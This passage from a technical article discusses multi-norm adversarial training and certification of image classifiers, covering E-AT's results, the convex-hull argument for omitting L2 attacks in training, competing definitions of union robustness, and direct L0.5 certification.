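| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |

E-AT never used an L2 attack in training, yet its accuracy under L2 attack was only 2.3 points below that of L2 training and slightly above that of MAX and MSD. MAX's accuracy in the union was 1.6 points higher than E-AT's, but MAX took almost three times as long to train.

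SAT is the fairest comparison with E-AT because it takes the same amount of computation and differs mainly in using L2 for a third of its training. SAT's accuracy in the union was 2 points lower. On a larger Wide ResNet, the difference shrank to 0.7 points, and it reversed when E-AT chose between its two norms at random. Leaving out L2 therefore did little harm in either network, but the evidence that it improves accuracy in the union is weaker.

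Networks trained for robustness in several norms still lose some robustness in each. No method in the table matches L-infinity training under L-infinity attack or L1 training under L1 attack. In their own experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on several attacks usually made 5 to 10 per cent more errors than networks trained against each attack alone.

### Is the hull the reason?

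The CIFAR-10 accuracies do not by themselves show that the hull explains E-AT's success under L2. Training on L1 attacks alone gave 64.9 per cent accuracy under L2 attack, and adding L-infinity attacks raised this by only 1.5 points. Croce and Hein report four further results that are more directly relevant to the hull explanation.

During training, MAX usually selected the L-infinity attack as the most damaging. It selected L1 three to four times less often and L2 almost never. MSD also took almost no L2 steps. For these networks and radii, L2 attacks therefore contributed almost nothing, even to methods that included them.

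Another experiment varied the L1 and L-infinity radii while keeping the L2 radius inside the hull at about 0.62. The pairs ranged from an L1 radius of 6 with an L-infinity radius of 16/255 to an L1 radius of 24 with 4/255, which raises the L2 radius inside the union from 0.13 to 0.44. If the union determined L2 robustness, the networks should have differed greatly, but their accuracies were similar under L2 attacks of different sizes. This is good evidence that the hull determines L2 robustness. However, all the networks began as the same L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 and were trained for only three more passes through the data, so some of the similarity may come from their shared starting point.

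On MNIST, the hull for an L1 radius of 10 and an L-infinity radius of 0.3 contains an L2 ball of radius 1.7, which is smaller than the radius of 2 used in the tests. E-AT reached only 56.4 per cent accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 65.7 per cent for SAT and 70.7 per cent for L2 training. Raising the training radii to 14 and 0.33 enlarges the L2 ball in the hull to a radius of 2.16. Fine-tuning an L2-trained network with these larger radii kept its L2 accuracy at 65.9 per cent and gave 56.2 per cent in the union, above SAT's 53.9 per cent. Training from scratch with the larger radii, however, gave worse results in the union, which the geometry does not predict.

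The ImageNet comparison is closer to a direct test of redundancy, because Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same networks in different ways. Both networks in the table, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer XCiT-S, started with L-infinity training and then had one further pass through the data.

| Network | Fine-tuning | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
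| ResNet-50 | L2 only | 25.5% | 41.5% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | L1 only | 18.0% | 37.6% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-50 | E-AT | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% |
| XCiT-S | None | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
| XCiT-S | L2 only | 35.9% | 51.4% | 9.5% |
| XCiT-S | L1 only | 25.2% | 47.1% | 33.9% |
| XCiT-S | E-AT | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% |

Under L2 attack, E-AT, which trains on L1 and L-infinity, came within half a point of L2 fine-tuning for both networks. L1 fine-tuning alone fell about 4 points short, so combining L1 with L-infinity mattered more here than on CIFAR-10. Judged by measured robustness, L2 training is redundant at these radii once a network trains on the other two norms.

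The argument is a heuristic for deep networks. The theorem applies to a ReLU network only if the whole hull lies within one of the network's affine regions, and nothing guarantees this at the usual radii. The ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch have no such regions because they use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Croce and Hein conjecture that the result extends from linear classifiers to deep networks, but they support this with attacks rather than proofs, so a stronger L2 attack could find errors that theirs missed.

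### When the L2 radius is larger

The case for omitting L2 depends on the radii, and some recent work uses radii for which it does not hold. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to a method by Jiang and Singh for training on several norms. It reports the best union accuracy to date for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two settings. The hull formula gives an L2 radius below the tested one in both:

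| L1 radius | L-infinity radius | L2 radius inside the hull | L2 radius tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2/255 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 8/255 | 0.61 | 1.5 |

Even a linear classifier could withstand the L1 and L-infinity attacks in these settings but fail under the L2 attack. In the second setting, the tested L2 radius is almost two and a half times that of the largest L2 ball inside the hull. Including L2 attacks in training may therefore help here, although it did not in the E-AT experiments.

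Recent papers also use "union" for different quantities. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes a method for reducing trade-offs in adversarial training and compares it with E-AT and MSD, but defines union robustness as the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. Under that definition, the ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity alone would score 53.9 per cent and the E-AT network 54.7 per cent. When an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, the same networks score 6.3 and 42.4 per cent. The average omits L1, the norm under which L-infinity training is weakest, and lets success under one attack offset failure under another.

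### Exponents below 1

The hull formula covers only exponents from 1 to infinity, so it doesn't apply directly to L0 or L0.5. An L1 certificate of radius 12 gives L0 protection for up to 12 changed values, and the hull doesn't raise that limit, because changing 13 values by 1 each gives a point outside both the L1 ball and the hull.

In experiments, robustness can also extend to attacks under a norm not used in training. Croce and Hein attacked Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 by changing up to 18 pixels, or 54 values. Under this L0 attack, the network trained with E-AT classified 39.5 per cent of images correctly, compared with 40.9 per cent for one trained on L1 alone, 13.2 per cent for L2 alone and 7.3 per cent for L-infinity alone. Most of E-AT's protection therefore seems to come from training on L1 attacks. The comparison includes no network trained on L0 attacks, so it can't show whether such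 training would be redundant.

If we ignore the limits on pixel values, a linear classifier that is robust on the L0.5 ball is also robust on the L1 ball of equal radius, and vice versa. The L0.5 ball is star-shaped and its tips are the corners of the L1 ball, so the two balls have the same convex hull. The pixel limits break this equivalence because they cut off the tips. At a radius of 12, the L1 ball then allows 12 values to change by 1 each, while the L0.5 ball allows only three.

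L0.5 robustness can be certified directly, without a certificate for another norm. Levine and Feizi build a classifier that receives, in place of each pixel value, only the ends of an interval containing it. The intervals vary from one evaluation to the next, and the final prediction averages many evaluations. An evaluation gives the same output for two images whose pixel values all fall into the same intervals, so a small change to the image can affect only a small fraction of the evaluations.

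The interval widths are chosen so that a change of size δ in one value crosses a divider with probability √δ/α, where α is a constant. The average score for each class can then change by at most the sum of these probabilities. The certified L0.5 radius is therefore the square of α times half the gap between the top two classes' average scores. With α = 18 and a gap of 0.8, the radius is (18 × 0.4)², or about 52. Image values have only 256 levels, so a fixed, finite set of evaluations gives the average exactly and the certificate holds with certainty.

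The alternative is to convert an L1 certificate into an L0.5 certificate. Since no value can change by more than 1, an L1 radius of R guarantees an L0.5 radius of R² when R is at least 1. The table compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10, using the better of two training methods for each.

| Threat model | Certified accuracy, converted from L1 | Certified accuracy, direct |
|---|---|---|
| L0.5, radius 20 | 35.6% | 49.8% |
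| L0.5, radius 40 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| L0.5, radius 80 | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| L1/3, radius 720 | 6.1% | 20.8% |

The direct method does better because it gives the classifier more information about the image. With α = 18, both methods completely hide 17 of every 18 values in a typical evaluation. But the direct method separates two values that differ by 0.01 ten times as often as the L1 method, since √0.01 is 0.1. This extra detail can help the classifier recognise the image without weakening the L0.5 guarantee.

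An L0.5 certificate of radius 80 covers complete changes to eight values, but almost none of the L0.5 noise in Siedel and colleagues' tests, where the radii start at 25,000. The same construction works with p = 0, where each value is either fully visible or fully hidden. Levine and Feizi found that the resulting L0 certificates were somewhat weaker than those from an earlier randomised method but much faster to compute.
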